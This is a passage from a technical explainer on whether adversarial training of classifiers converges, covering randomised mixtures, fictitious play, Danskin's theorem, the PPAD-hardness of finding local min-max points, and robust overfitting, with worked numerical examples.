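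Meunier and colleagues prove that for any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, randomised players can always get as close to an equilibrium as they like. An exact equilibrium exists if, for example, the developer chooses from a finite set of models. They also prove that randomisation is unnecessary if the loss is convex in the parameters and the parameter set is convex. However, they cite work showing that no convex loss is a good substitute for the number of errors under attack.

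Choosing between networks at random may improve robustness in practice, but how much is unclear. Pinot and colleagues combined an adversarially trained network with a second one trained on attacks against the first, and used the second for a random 20% of inputs. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 42% to 55% under a version of PGD adapted to the mixture, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 83% to 80%. Meunier and colleagues trained all the networks in a mixture against attacks on the whole mixture, and gained only a little over one percentage point. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Both gains were measured against particular attacks, and a better attack on mixtures could shrink them.

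### Keeping old attacks and taking smaller steps

Two remedies are simpler than randomising and still produce a single model. The developer can train on all past attacks instead of only the latest, or move the model only part of the way towards its best response. The table applies both to the one-feature example. In the third column, the developer keeps the original data and every batch of attacks, and counts each batch equally. In the fourth, each round moves the model's weight a tenth of the way to its best response.

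| Round | Refit to latest attacks | Refit to everything so far | Move a tenth of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | −0.200 | −0.050 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.043 |
| 3 | −0.200 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.400 | −0.020 | −0.003 |
| 5 | −0.200 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| 6 | 0.400 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

If all the data is kept, the weight is the average of the attacked means. Two batches with mean −0.2 cancel one with mean 0.4, so the weight approaches zero and is never more than 0.3/n from it after n batches. The mixture of old attacks also reproduces the equilibrium attack, because two thirds of the batches are shifted down by 0.3 and one third up by 0.3. The average shift is therefore −0.1, which is what the attacker needs to remove the information from the feature.

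If each round moves the weight a fixed fraction η of the way towards its newly fitted value, the weight ends up oscillating within the range −0.2η to 0.4η. The swings are widest with full refitting, where η = 1. Keeping all the data is equivalent to taking smaller and smaller steps, because adding the nth batch to an average moves the average 1/n of the way towards the new value.

Keeping all past attacks always works in Balcan and colleagues' game, by a standard argument from online learning. Because of the regularisation term, a developer who refits to all the attacks so far has an average loss over T rounds at most order (ln T)/T above that of the best single model in hindsight. That model's average loss is at most the lowest possible robust loss. The attacker uses the strongest attack each round, so the developer's average loss is also the average robust loss of the models. Since the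 loss is convex in the weights, averaging the models' weights gives a model whose robust loss is within order (ln T)/T of the minimum. This doesn't contradict Charles and colleagues' exponential lower bound, because there the developer also keeps every attack but may pick any model that fits the data, while here the regularised loss determines the choice.

Balcan and colleagues' MNIST experiment supports taking small steps. When the developer took only one gradient step per round, alternating training was about as robust as minimising the loss with the attack built in. Robust accuracy was about 10 points lower with two steps than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three. The extra steps brought the model closer to its best response to the latest attacks, and so closer to the cycle. Hofbauer and Sorin (2006) prove in *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games* that, for a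 broader class of games, players who move gradually towards their best responses converge. Their result requires a payoff that is convex in one player's choice and concave in the other's, a condition that deep networks don't meet.

### Averages that settle while the players keep moving

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player chooses the best response to the average of all the opponent's earlier choices. In adversarial training, this means the attacker attacks a random mixture of all earlier models, and the defender trains on all earlier attacks. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages converge to the set of equilibria in any zero-sum game with finitely many choices.

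The players may never settle on one option, even as their average play approaches equilibrium. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Wang (2025) works through an example in rock-paper-scissors. The players choose the first option once, the second three times, the third five times, the first again seven times, and so on. After 900 rounds, they have chosen the three options 280, 300 and 320 times, close to the equilibrium of a third each. By switching from their average strategies, the two players could then gain a total of about 0.044 points per game, where a win is worth 1. This total falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

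Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play is always at least this fast. Wang disproved this with a game in which each player has ten options and halving the gap takes eight times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, later showed that there is no limit to how slow the rate can be. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 options per player in which the gap shrinks only in proportion to t<sup>−1/k</sup>. With k = 8, each player has 76 options, and halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. A computer has checked the proof. These games were built for the proof, so they don't show that fictitious play would be this slow for adversarial training, but they rule out a general guarantee of fast convergence.

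Even the averages may not approach a single point. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives an example in which a player can choose the first of two options with any probability from a quarter to three quarters and still be at equilibrium. The player's average keeps moving forever, however the players break ties. Moon also notes Lloyd Shapley's 1963 result that fictitious play can fail to reach any equilibrium in games that aren't zero-sum. Adversarial training isn't zero-sum if the attacker's gain from a successful attack is larger than the developer's loss in some cases and smaller in others.

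No-regret methods make smaller changes. A player's regret is the average amount by which they do worse than the best fixed choice in hindsight. In a zero-sum game, if both players' regret falls to zero, their average strategies approach equilibrium. Multiplicative weights, one such method, gives each model in a fixed set a probability and lowers it after every round in proportion to the model's loss. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, show that this method takes on the order of (ln n)/δ² rounds to bring a mixture of n models within δ of equilibrium, if an oracle finds the best attack in each round. For ten models, a loss between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.1, their analysis gives about 920 rounds.

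The latest strategies can also keep cycling under no-regret methods. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove this in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* for a large family of these methods in continuous time. If the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their options, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. These methods can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium, in which neither player randomizes. In discrete rounds, multiplicative weights can do worse. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) explains that play moves outwards until the players use some options almost exclusively, even if an equilibrium requires them all.

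Some modified methods make the latest strategies converge. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) proves this for one of them in finite games with a unique equilibrium, if the step size is small enough. All these results assume the game stays the same. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) shows that even the averages can fail to converge if the payoffs change periodically, although the equilibrium stays fixed.

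Averaging is also harder for deep networks. In a linear model with a convex loss, the developer can average the weights and deploy the result. But averaging the parameters of two very different deep networks may produce one that doesn't work, so the guarantee applies only to a mixture that picks one of the earlier networks at random for each input. Attacking a mixture of 100 networks requires running all 100 at every attack step. Pinot and colleagues consider fictitious play impractical for image datasets for this reason, and *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) makes the same objection to other methods that store every past strategy.

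### From linear models to deep networks

Balcan and colleagues prove that adversarial training can cycle, but not that it usually does. They assume that both players find their exact best response every round, and acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. The per-step form takes one small training step per batch of attacks, so it is closer to the fourth column of the table than to the second. The batch form is at greater risk of cycling, since a developer may train the model to completion on each new set of attacks. Mixing in attacks from earlier rounds then matters more, though there is no guarantee for deep networks like the one for the linear game.

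Deep networks also differ from the linear model in ways that could make cycling more or less likely. A linear model has one weight per feature, so it can't rely on a feature for some inputs and ignore it for others. A deep network can, so it may be able to fix one failure without undoing an earlier fix. But no formula gives the strongest attack on a deep network, so the developer can't build the attacker's reaction into the loss exactly.

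If a network went through a cycle like the one in the example, attacks from two rounds earlier would start working again. Old attacks mostly failed against both Gupta and colleagues' picture classifier and Gemini 2.5. A single comparison between two models can't reveal a cycle, but both results look more like an attacker finding new weaknesses than a model returning to old ones.

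## Does every training step help, and how hard is a stable point to find?

In Balcan and colleagues' MNIST experiment, small training steps largely avoided the damage that fuller refits caused. But even if the attacker has found the worst attack, a small step that lowers the loss on that attack may not lower the robust loss when several attacks tie for the worst. Mądry and colleagues published a proof that such a step does lower the robust loss, but the proof fails when there are ties.

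### Danskin's theorem and the false corollary

Danskin's theorem, from 1966, gives the slope of a function defined by a maximum. For a single training input, let g(θ, δ) be the model's loss when the attacker makes the change δ, and let φ(θ) be the largest loss that any allowed change can cause. The theorem assumes that the set of allowed changes is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and varies continuously. If the developer moves the parameters in a direction h, the worst-case loss φ then changes at the rate

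$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)}\langle h,\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta)\rangle$$

where 𝒮*(θ) is the set of worst attacks, meaning all those that tie for the highest loss. The loss on each of these attacks changes at its own rate, and the maximum follows whichever rises fastest or falls slowest.

If there is only one worst attack, the robust loss φ has an ordinary gradient, which equals the gradient of the loss on that attack, so the usual update in adversarial training is ordinary gradient descent on φ. Mądry and colleagues went further, stating in a corollary that stepping against the gradient of the loss on any worst attack lowers φ, as long as that gradient isn't zero, even if several attacks tie for worst.

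Their proof sets h equal to the gradient on the chosen attack. The formula then gives a rate of increase of at least the gradient's squared length, so φ rises in that direction. From this they concluded that φ falls in the opposite direction. That would follow if φ were smooth, but φ is a maximum over attacks and can have a kink, where it can rise in both directions.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, showed that the corollary is false. One of them, Cevher, gives a short counterexample in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023). The model has one parameter θ, the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every attack gives a loss of 0, so δ = 1 is as strong as any other. The gradient with respect to θ at δ = 1 is 1. By the corollary, lowering θ should therefore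 reduce the worst-case loss. But at θ = −0.1 the attacker switches to δ = −1, and the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 0.1.

### Weakening one attack can strengthen another

In that example the model was already at its best setting, so no step could have helped. The update can also go wrong when a better model is close by. Suppose a model has two parameters, and attacks A and B tie for the worst, each with a loss of 1. The gradient of the loss is (1, 0) on A and (−2, 1) on B.

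If the search returns A, the developer steps in the direction (−1, 0). The loss on A falls at a rate of 1, but the loss on B rises at a rate of (−2) × (−1) + 1 × 0 = 2, so the robust loss also rises at a rate of 2. If the developer trains on B instead, the step is in the direction (2, −1). The loss on B then falls at a rate of 5, but the loss on A rises at a rate of 2, and so does the robust loss. A smaller learning rate makes the increase smaller but doesn't turn it into a decrease.

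Exact ties may be rare in real networks, but near-ties have the same effect unless the steps are tiny. If the loss on B starts 0.01 below the loss on A, a step of length s in the direction (−1, 0) lowers the robust loss only if s is less than 0.005. Near-ties seem to be common. In the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher shows that attack searches from different starting points end at clearly different changes to the picture with similar losses. Mądry and colleagues had already found the same pattern with 100,000 restarts.

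Training can still make progress after a step that raises the robust loss. The table continues the example with a learning rate of 0.1, assuming both losses are linear in the parameters. At each step the search finds whichever attack is worse, choosing A if they tie.

| Step | Attack trained on | Loss on A | Loss on B | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
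| 2 | B | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 3 | A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | A | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | B | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 6 | A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 7 | A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | B | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 9 | A | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The robust loss is no lower than at the start for the first nine steps. It falls to 0.9 at the tenth, where the attacks tie again, and the next ten steps lower it by another 0.1. Something similar happens whenever the loss is convex in the parameters. A small enough step against any worst attack moves the parameters closer to the best ones, even if the robust loss temporarily rises. Deep networks have no such guarantee, but Cevher tells students that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

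### A step that weakens every worst attack

The developer can avoid the zigzag by taking all the worst attacks into account at once. The method is to form weighted averages of their gradients, with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1, and find the shortest one. In the example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give

$$0.7\,(1,0)+0.3\,(-2,1)=(0.1,\,0.3)$$

A step in the opposite direction, (−0.1, −0.3), lowers the losses on A and B at the same rate of 0.1. The weights match the table, where seven of the ten steps trained on A and three on B, and together moved the parameters by (−0.1, −0.3).

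This works for any number of attacks. If v is the shortest weighted average of the gradients, its inner product with each attack's gradient is at least the squared length of v, because otherwise adding a little more weight to that gradient would make v shorter. If v is nonzero, a small step along −v therefore lowers the loss on every worst attack. If v is zero, no direction lowers all these losses to first order, and the model is at a stationary point of the robust loss. This happens at θ = 0 in Cevher's example, where the gradients range from −1 to 1 and can average to zero.

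Latorre and colleagues turned this into a training method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It searches for several strong attacks instead of the one used in PGD training, and combines their gradients into a direction that weakens all of them. With ten attacks of seven steps each, a batch would need about 80 pairs of forward and backward passes instead of the 8 needed for one attack, and the developer would also have to store ten gradients, each as large as the model. Even then, DDi doesn't guarantee protection against a worst attack that all ten searches miss. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adapts DDi to models that process text.

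Latorre and colleagues tested DDi on CIFAR-10, using networks with smooth neurons and no batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using statistics of the current batch. Robust accuracy rose faster early in training than with PGD, and training was more stable. But PGD still did better on networks with ReLU neurons and batch normalisation, both of which are standard in image classifiers, so correcting the flaw in the corollary has not produced a better way to train the usual networks. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory can't explain why PGD did better on these networks.

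One possible reason is that attacks on real pictures conflict less than A and B do. A step against one attack also weakens another if the angle between their gradients is below 90 degrees, but the angle for A and B is about 153 degrees. In *Robust Optimization for Adversarial Deep Learning*, März (2023) compared the directions of parameter gradients on ImageNet to explain why adversarial training succeeds without Danskin's guarantee. März sees adversarial training as a kind of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples.

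### When the search misses the worst attack

The recovery in the table depends on the search finding whichever attack is currently worst. Suppose it can only find A. After ten steps, the loss on A is 0, so the developer sees a perfect result, but the loss on B and the robust loss have both risen from 1 to 3. Catastrophic overfitting is a real example of this kind of failure, where one-step attacks correspond to A and PGD corresponds to B.

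Mądry and colleagues knew that PGD finds only local peaks. They argued that a peak is still the true maximum over some smaller region of allowed changes, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. Training then makes progress against that weaker attacker. This is a reasonable account of what a training step achieves, but attacks outside the region can still get stronger.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that a training step can be misleading if the attack is far from the maximum. They found that searches often stop too soon. They ran two of the attacks in AutoAttack for much longer than the default on 88 pictures from CIFAR-10 and 85 from a subset of ImageNet. The best attack often came after the default stopping point, and the number of iterations needed varied from picture to picture. Even limits of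 500 iterations for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet were sometimes too low, while adversarial training typically uses about ten.

Longer searches can't solve the problem in general, because finding the worst attack on a ReLU network is NP-hard. An efficient method that worked for every such network would also solve a large family of other problems that have no known efficient solution. März includes a proof that checking a ReLU network for adversarial examples is NP-hard, based on the idea that a network can encode a logic puzzle.

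Take a puzzle with m conditions on yes-or-no variables, each involving three of them, such as "a or b or not c". Deciding whether some choice of values meets all the conditions is a standard NP-hard problem. Now build a network with one input per variable. Every input starts at 0.5, and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.5, so it can end up anywhere from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). For the condition above, the network computes

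$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1-a-b-(1-c)\bigr)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the result is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails. The network adds up these results and subtracts a penalty of m times each input's distance from the nearer of 0 and 1, which ReLU neurons can also compute. The penalty is large enough that rounding an input to 0 or 1 never lowers the total. The total can therefore exceed m − ½ only if some choice of yes-or-no values meets all m conditions. If the network changes its answer at that point, the attacker can fool it exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

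The proof rules out an efficient search that is guaranteed to find the worst attacks on every network, unless all the problems in the family are easy. It doesn't show that the worst attacks on a network trained on photographs are hard to find, because such a network doesn't, as far as anyone knows, encode a difficult logic puzzle.

### Different objectives for the attacker and the developer

Even an exact search can miss a successful attack if it maximises the wrong quantity. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that the attack with the highest cross-entropy may leave the model's answer correct while another attack makes it wrong.

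Their example has ten classes. One attack makes the model very unsure, giving the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09, and the other eight 0.10 each. The correct class still has the highest probability, so the attack fails. A second attack gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so it succeeds. Cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first attack and 0.71 for the second. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will choose the first and conclude that the model is robust on this input.

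Robey and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that using cross-entropy in this way voids all guarantees of robustness. If the highest cross-entropy any attack can cause is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half of the probability and no attack works. With only two classes, the problem can't arise, because the attack that most lowers the correct class's probability is also the most likely to change the answer. But a CIFAR-10 classifier has ten classes, and its loss under attack is often well above 0.69.

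Their solution is to give the two sides different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The developer still minimises cross-entropy, because a low value rules out mistakes. The attacker instead maximises the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class. If this difference is positive, the model gives a wrong answer. If its maximum over all wrong classes and allowed changes is zero or less, no attack can make a wrong class outscore the correct one.

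The resulting attack, called BETA (best targeted attack), runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the best result. With ten classes, it runs nine searches. By the pass-counting rule, training with ten attack steps per search then takes about 91 pairs of passes per batch instead of 11, and the gap grows with the number of classes.

BETA works very well as an attack. Robey and colleagues ran it for 30 steps without restarts on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models available. Its estimates of robust accuracy differed by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points from those of AutoAttack, which used 100 iterations and five restarts.

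The benefit for training is less clear. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, first for the best model saved during training and then for the last one. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Attack used in training | No attack | PGD, 40 steps | BETA, 10 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7%, 83.2% | 45.9%, 39.5% | 43.6%, 40.2% | 44.4%, 42.6% |
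| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4%, 85.3% | 45.2%, 45.0% | 44.5%, 44.4% | 44.3%, 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1%, 81.7% | 49.2%, 48.7% | 46.9%, 45.9% | 45.3%, 45.3% |

With ten steps each, the best models from PGD and BETA training are about equally robust. The final models differ more, because PGD training lost robustness late in the run while BETA training lost almost none. BETA's final model leads by 5.5 points under 40-step PGD but only 1.5 points under APGD. BETA with 20 steps scores higher still, but its searches take about 18 times as many attack steps as ten-step PGD.

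Separate objectives also make convergence harder to prove. With a single objective, Danskin's theorem at least covers inputs that have a unique worst attack. In BETA training, the attack doesn't maximise the function that the developer minimises, so the theorem doesn't apply even to those inputs, and the update omits the part of the gradient that Fiez and colleagues include.

### Stable pairs of model and attack

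A developer might settle for less than the true worst attack and look only for a pair of model and attack that is stable under small changes. At such a local min-max point, no small change to the model lowers the loss on the current attack, and no small change to the attack raises it, to first order. With a tolerance of τ, the conditions are

$$\max_{\theta'}\,\langle \nabla_\theta L,\;\theta-\theta'\rangle\le\tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\delta'}\,\langle \nabla_\delta L,\;\delta'-\delta\rangle\le\tau$$

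where θ′ and δ′ range over everything the developer and the attacker are allowed to choose, and δ contains the changes to all the training inputs. The second condition is the one that Wang and colleagues' FOSC measures.

Gradient descent-ascent also leaves these points unchanged. In this procedure, the developer takes a gradient step that lowers the loss, the attacker takes one that raises it, and each stays within its own limits. If the loss is smooth and both sets of choices are convex, closed and bounded, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such point exists, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to find one.

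Complexity theorists put problems of this kind in a class called PPAD. Its defining problem, End-of-the-Line, is like following roads between towns. Each town has at most one road leading in and at most one leading out, and two short programs compute the next and previous towns. You start in a town with a road out but none in, and have to find another town where a line of roads begins or ends. There must be one, because the number of towns is finite and your route can never return to a town it has visited, since that town would need an extra road in. But if each town's name is a string of 100 bits, there can be about 10<sup>30</sup> towns, and following the roads to the end could take almost that many steps.

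PPAD contains every problem that can be efficiently translated into this one. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in PPAD. The most famous example is finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game with finitely many choices. No known method solves a PPAD-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

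In 2020, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that finding a local min-max point is PPAD-hard if the choices open to one player depend on what the other chooses. This left the question open for adversarial training, where the limit on pixel changes doesn't depend on the model's parameters. In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each player has separate constraints, even if the only constraint is that every variable lies between 0 and 1. Therefore, no algorithm can find such points for all smooth functions in time polynomial in the problem's size and 1/τ, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

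The earlier proofs used linked constraints to keep the two players' choices, x and y, close together. They gave the players the payoff ⟨F(x), x − y⟩ for some function F. When x and y are nearly equal, finding a stable pair amounts to solving a problem about F that is already known to be PPAD-hard. This approach is hard to use without linked constraints, because in a zero-sum game any payoff that rewards one player for matching the other also rewards the other for moving away.

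Bernasconi and Castiglioni get round this by combining two PPAD-hard problems so that any stable pair solves one or the other. The first is a circuit problem. They encode the circuit in the payoff and represent each of its values by whether the two players' variables are close together or far apart. If every part of the circuit works properly, a stable pair gives a solution to the circuit problem. A part can fail only if the players' variables are close together when they should be far apart, and in that case the stable pair solves the second problem, which is built into that part of the payoff.

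### Why gradient descent alone is easier

Ordinary training also involves a non-convex loss, but finding an approximate stationary point is much easier because each gradient step can be made to lower the loss. Suppose the gradient changes by at most H per unit of distance. A gradient step of size 1/H then lowers the loss by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2H. If H is 10, every step at which the gradient is longer than 0.1 lowers the loss by at least 0.0005. If the loss starts at 1 and can't go below 0, there can be at most 2,000 such steps, so gradient descent must reach a gradient of length 0.1 or less within that many steps. Mathematicians call a quantity that falls at every step a potential function.

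In gradient descent-ascent, the loss can't play this role, since one player's step lowers it and the other's raises it. The function θδ from Cevher's counterexample illustrates the problem. If θ starts at 0.5 and δ at 0, and both players take steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the pair circles the stable point (0, 0) and the loss alternates between positive and negative. After 63 steps, the pair has gone around about once, but its distance from the stable point has grown from 0.5 to 0.68.

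This function is simple, and other methods solve it easily. But Bernasconi and Castiglioni's theorem makes it very unlikely that a better choice of quantity would fall steadily in every min-max problem. If there were always an easily computed quantity between 0 and 1, and an easily computed step that lowered it by at least some fixed amount until the pair was stable, repeating that step would find a stable pair in polynomial time, which would make every problem in PPAD easy.

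Restricting the problem can bring a potential function back, as Fiez and colleagues do by fixing the attack algorithm in advance.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that hardness is a more fundamental reason why adversarial systems have been difficult to train. Hardness may be part of the explanation, but the theorem doesn't establish that. The hard functions in the proof encode specially designed circuits, and nobody has shown that the loss of a trained image classifier or language model contains anything similar. The theorem also doesn't give the number of steps needed for a network of a particular size, and an algorithm that fails on some functions may succeed on most of the problems people want to solve.

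## If training settles, does robustness on new data settle too?

In practice, the robust loss on the training data usually falls, even for networks that no convergence theorem covers, but this doesn't mean that the model is becoming more robust on new data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that a network can get steadily better at withstanding attacks on its training images while getting worse at withstanding the same attacks on new ones. They named this robust overfitting.

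"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" reports a repeat of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, using ten-step PGD for 200 epochs and dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test pictures peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the robust loss on the training pictures kept falling. Training was converging in sense 2 (the loss) while getting worse in sense 4 (attacks on new inputs). Accuracy on unaltered test pictures rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so a developer who watched only that and the training loss would have missed the drop in robust accuracy.

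The same thing happened on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel (of 255) | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figures are the least certain. Rice and colleagues continued training a network another team had released, and its robust accuracy still varied by about 9 points over the last five epochs.

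Testing a model with a stronger attack on its training pictures reveals catastrophic overfitting, but detecting robust overfitting requires pictures the model wasn't trained on. One-step training can cause robust overfitting without catastrophic overfitting. When the step was small enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting, robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

The cut in the learning rate seems to contribute to overfitting, but it isn't the only cause. When Rice and colleagues lowered the rate gradually, the curves were smoother, but the network still overfitted and its best result was worse. On SVHN, where they started with a lower rate, overfitting began before the first cut. Wider networks were more robust both at their best and at the end of training, but they still ended less robust than they had been at their best.

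### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to keep the model from the epoch at which it was most robust. Rice and colleagues found that PGD training, stopped at that point, reached 57.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 56.6% for TRADES under the same architecture and attack. TRADES is a newer method that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when an attack changes the model's predicted probabilities, and researchers had regarded its result as a substantial improvement on PGD training. The published TRADES figure also came from a model saved early, soon after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

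They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from more elaborate methods. The comparison with TRADES used the test pictures to choose when to stop, which could have inflated both methods' scores. To check this, they set aside 1,000 training pictures and used those to choose the stopping point for a smaller network. It reached 53.1%, almost the same as the 53.3% from choosing with the test pictures.

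The comparison also holds under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, though both scores are lower. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard maintained by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists 53.4% for an early-stopped network from Rice and colleagues, who had reported 58%. It lists 53.1% for TRADES, which used a narrower network.

Other remedies for overfitting did no better on their own. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training picture, ended at 51.2% robust accuracy, and mixup, which blends pairs of pictures, ended at 50.9%. Penalising large weights either left the overfitting in place or restricted the network too much. Only adding more data did better. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 pictures labelled by an ordinary classifier, robust accuracy peaked at 59.8%, but it varied so much between epochs that the last five averaged only 52.9%, so they still had to choose the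 right epoch.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes robust overfitting as a central problem that early stopping and parameter averaging only partly solve. Less overfitting may partly explain why averaging helped PGD training in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

### Why robustness needs more data

*Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that learning to withstand attacks can take far more labelled examples than learning to classify unaltered inputs, even for very simple data. Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for two classes with bell-shaped distributions. For such data, one example can be enough for high accuracy on unaltered inputs, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, whatever the learning method.

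To see why, suppose that each input has 10,000 features, each with a mean of 0.173 in class 1 and −0.173 in class −1, and a standard deviation of 1. The learner reverses the signs of the class −1 examples, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. With a single training example, the weights are mostly noise. But the classifier multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the 10,000 products, so the noise largely cancels while the small differences between the classes accumulate. A new class 1 input gets an average score of 300, with a standard deviation of about 100, so the classifier is wrong only about 0.2% of the time.

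If an attacker can shift every feature by 0.1, the noise no longer cancels. The attacker shifts each feature against the sign of its weight, so a weight that is pure noise helps the attacker as much as any other. The attack lowers the score by about 810, which makes the classifier wrong on almost every new input. The learner needs about nine examples to reach 50% robust accuracy and 20 to exceed 99%. With a million features, and with the means and the attack reduced so that one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, the learner needs about 91 examples to reach 50% robust accuracy.

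The same classifier can look perfectly robust on its training data. When it is trained on five examples, each one has a score of about 2,300, because the classifier's weights include a fifth of that example. The attack lowers the score by only about 380, so it always fails on the training data, but it succeeds about 96% of the time on new inputs.

### Memorised examples and sharp minima

A deep network can even memorise examples that have nothing in common. In 2022, Dong and colleagues tested this by giving the training pictures random labels, so the network could only learn them by memorising which label belonged to which picture. TRADES still converged, and the network learned to give the random labels even under attack. PGD training didn't converge, and Dong and colleagues traced this kind of failure to unstable gradients.

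The networks therefore had enough capacity to memorise attacked pictures, but whether they did so depended on the training method. The TRADES result is an extreme case of convergence without robustness on new data. If ten classes are equally common and the labels are random, no model can be expected to get more than 10% of new pictures right, with or without an attack. Real labels are mostly informative, but a network can still memorise the answer for each of the hardest training pictures. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* lists memorisation of such examples as one of the main suspected causes of robust overfitting.

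The other main suspected cause is a sharp minimum, a setting of the parameters around which the loss rises steeply. The loss on new data has a slightly different shape from the loss on the training data, so its minimum is usually in a slightly different place. Suppose the two minima are 0.1 apart. If the loss has a curvature of 10 along the line between them, this distance adds 0.05 to the loss on new data (half the curvature times the squared distance). If the curvature is 100, it adds 0.5.

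In 2020, Liu and colleagues found that training against larger attacks leads to sharper minima and makes it harder for a network to escape a poor starting point. Feng and Paudice's finding that sharpness drifted downwards during adversarial training does not necessarily contradict this, because they tracked sharpness within training runs, while Liu and colleagues compared attacks of different sizes. Sharpness and memorisation could be two aspects of one process, since fitting an unusual example may require the loss to curve steeply around it.

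### When adversarial training makes a model less robust

With very little data, adversarial training can produce a less robust model than ordinary training. Clarysse and colleagues proved this in 2023 for a linear classifier in many dimensions. They also observed it in image experiments, using attacks that visibly remove information about the class, such as masking part of the picture.

Suppose one feature is always 6 in class 1 and −6 in class −1, and 5,000 other features are noise with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can move only the useful feature, by up to 3 towards zero. A robust classifier should ignore the noise. But with only 50 training examples, some combination of the noise features happens to separate the two classes by a distance of about 10 on each side. The classifier with the largest margin relies on the useful feature and this combination in the ratio 6 to 10.

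In adversarial training, the attack reduces the useful feature's 6 to 3, so its ratio to the accidental separation becomes 3 to 10. The classifier therefore relies more on the accidental separation, which doesn't help on new data. Under attack, the ordinary classifier gets about 96% of new inputs right and the adversarially trained one only 82%. With 500 training examples, the accidental separation shrinks to about 3 and both classifiers get more than 99% right.

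This mechanism requires an attack aimed at the useful feature. The usual small pixel changes are less selective. On the standard image datasets, adversarial training clearly helps. The network on the RobustBench leaderboard that was trained without it scores 0% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

### When overfitting does no harm

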